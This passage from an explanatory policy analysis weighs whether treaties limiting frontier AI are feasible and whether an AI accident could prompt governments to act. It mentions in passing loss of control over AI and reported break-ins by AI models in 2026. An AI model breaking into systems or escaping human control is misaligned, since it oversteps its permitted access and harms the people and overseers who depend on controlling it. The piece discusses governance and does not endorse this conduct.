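| A treaty that members can tighten quickly | Policy | Major powers would want a veto |
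| Thresholds that developers cannot game | Research | Test results depend on the tools and effort used |
| Inspections that protect secrets | Research | Much of the technology is unfinished |
| A safer substitute | Research | Nobody has one to sell |
| An alarm that both governments accept | Events | Incidents so far have been small or open to dispute |
| Fear of losing control of one's own AI | Leaders' beliefs | Leaders may fear their rival more |

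Governments can speed up the research by funding it, and better research could change what leaders believe, but funding does not guarantee a result. In a letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

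Governments could also create every condition marked "policy" and still have no limits on AI, because those conditions only make an agreement easier to reach or keep once leaders want one. The Multilateral Fund worked because India and China were willing to give up CFCs if they were paid enough. Neither the United States nor China has said what it would accept in exchange for limits on frontier AI.

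Leaders' beliefs can change quickly, though. In May, Trump and Xi had only agreed to talk. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) notes that concern about catastrophic risk had since put AI at the top of the agenda for their September meeting.

### Could an accident supply the alarm?

Wilkinson and colleagues, like Chesterman, think governments may need a crisis before they act. A crisis could weaken vetoes and force quick decisions. The crisis might be a financial crash caused by AI systems, a disaster involving autonomous weapons, or a loss of control over AI.

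The best historical support is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments set up a new international board to monitor the financial system and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Experts had understood both dangers beforehand, but governments acted only after the damage.

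These examples suggest that a crisis can produce an agreement within months, but the agreement may be narrow. The 1986 treaty required governments to share information but did not limit reactor construction. Covid-19 killed millions, but the Pandemic Agreement is still not in force. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and find that responses work best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist.

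The ozone hole fits that finding. Governments had already signed the Vienna Convention when scientists reported the hole, and negotiations on limits were about to start. The hole was also an unusually convenient warning, because it was dramatic and measurable, lay over a nearly empty continent, and left time to act.

An AI accident might be too small to persuade anyone, or so large that nobody could recover from it. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 had obvious alternative explanations, such as a misconfigured test. Governments may also treat the immediate cause of an accident without addressing the deeper one. After an apparently AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of government cyber defenses. These are sensible responses to hacking, but they do not make AI systems easier to control.

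A frightened government might even speed up AI development. If an American model caused a disaster, Chinese leaders could conclude that American developers were careless and that their own would do better. If the disaster looked like an attack, both countries might want more powerful AI for defense. A company that caused a smaller accident would have a strong reason to hide it, and might succeed if no rule required the company to report it.

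Anyone who relies on an accident is therefore betting that the first serious one will be alarming, easy to interpret and survivable. Governments can improve those odds cheaply. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend ready-to-sign draft treaties, safety institutes with the authority to respond in a crisis, tested methods for shutting models down, and private channels between rival governments. A smaller accident might then be enough to produce an agreement, because leaders would have a text to sign before the shock wore off.
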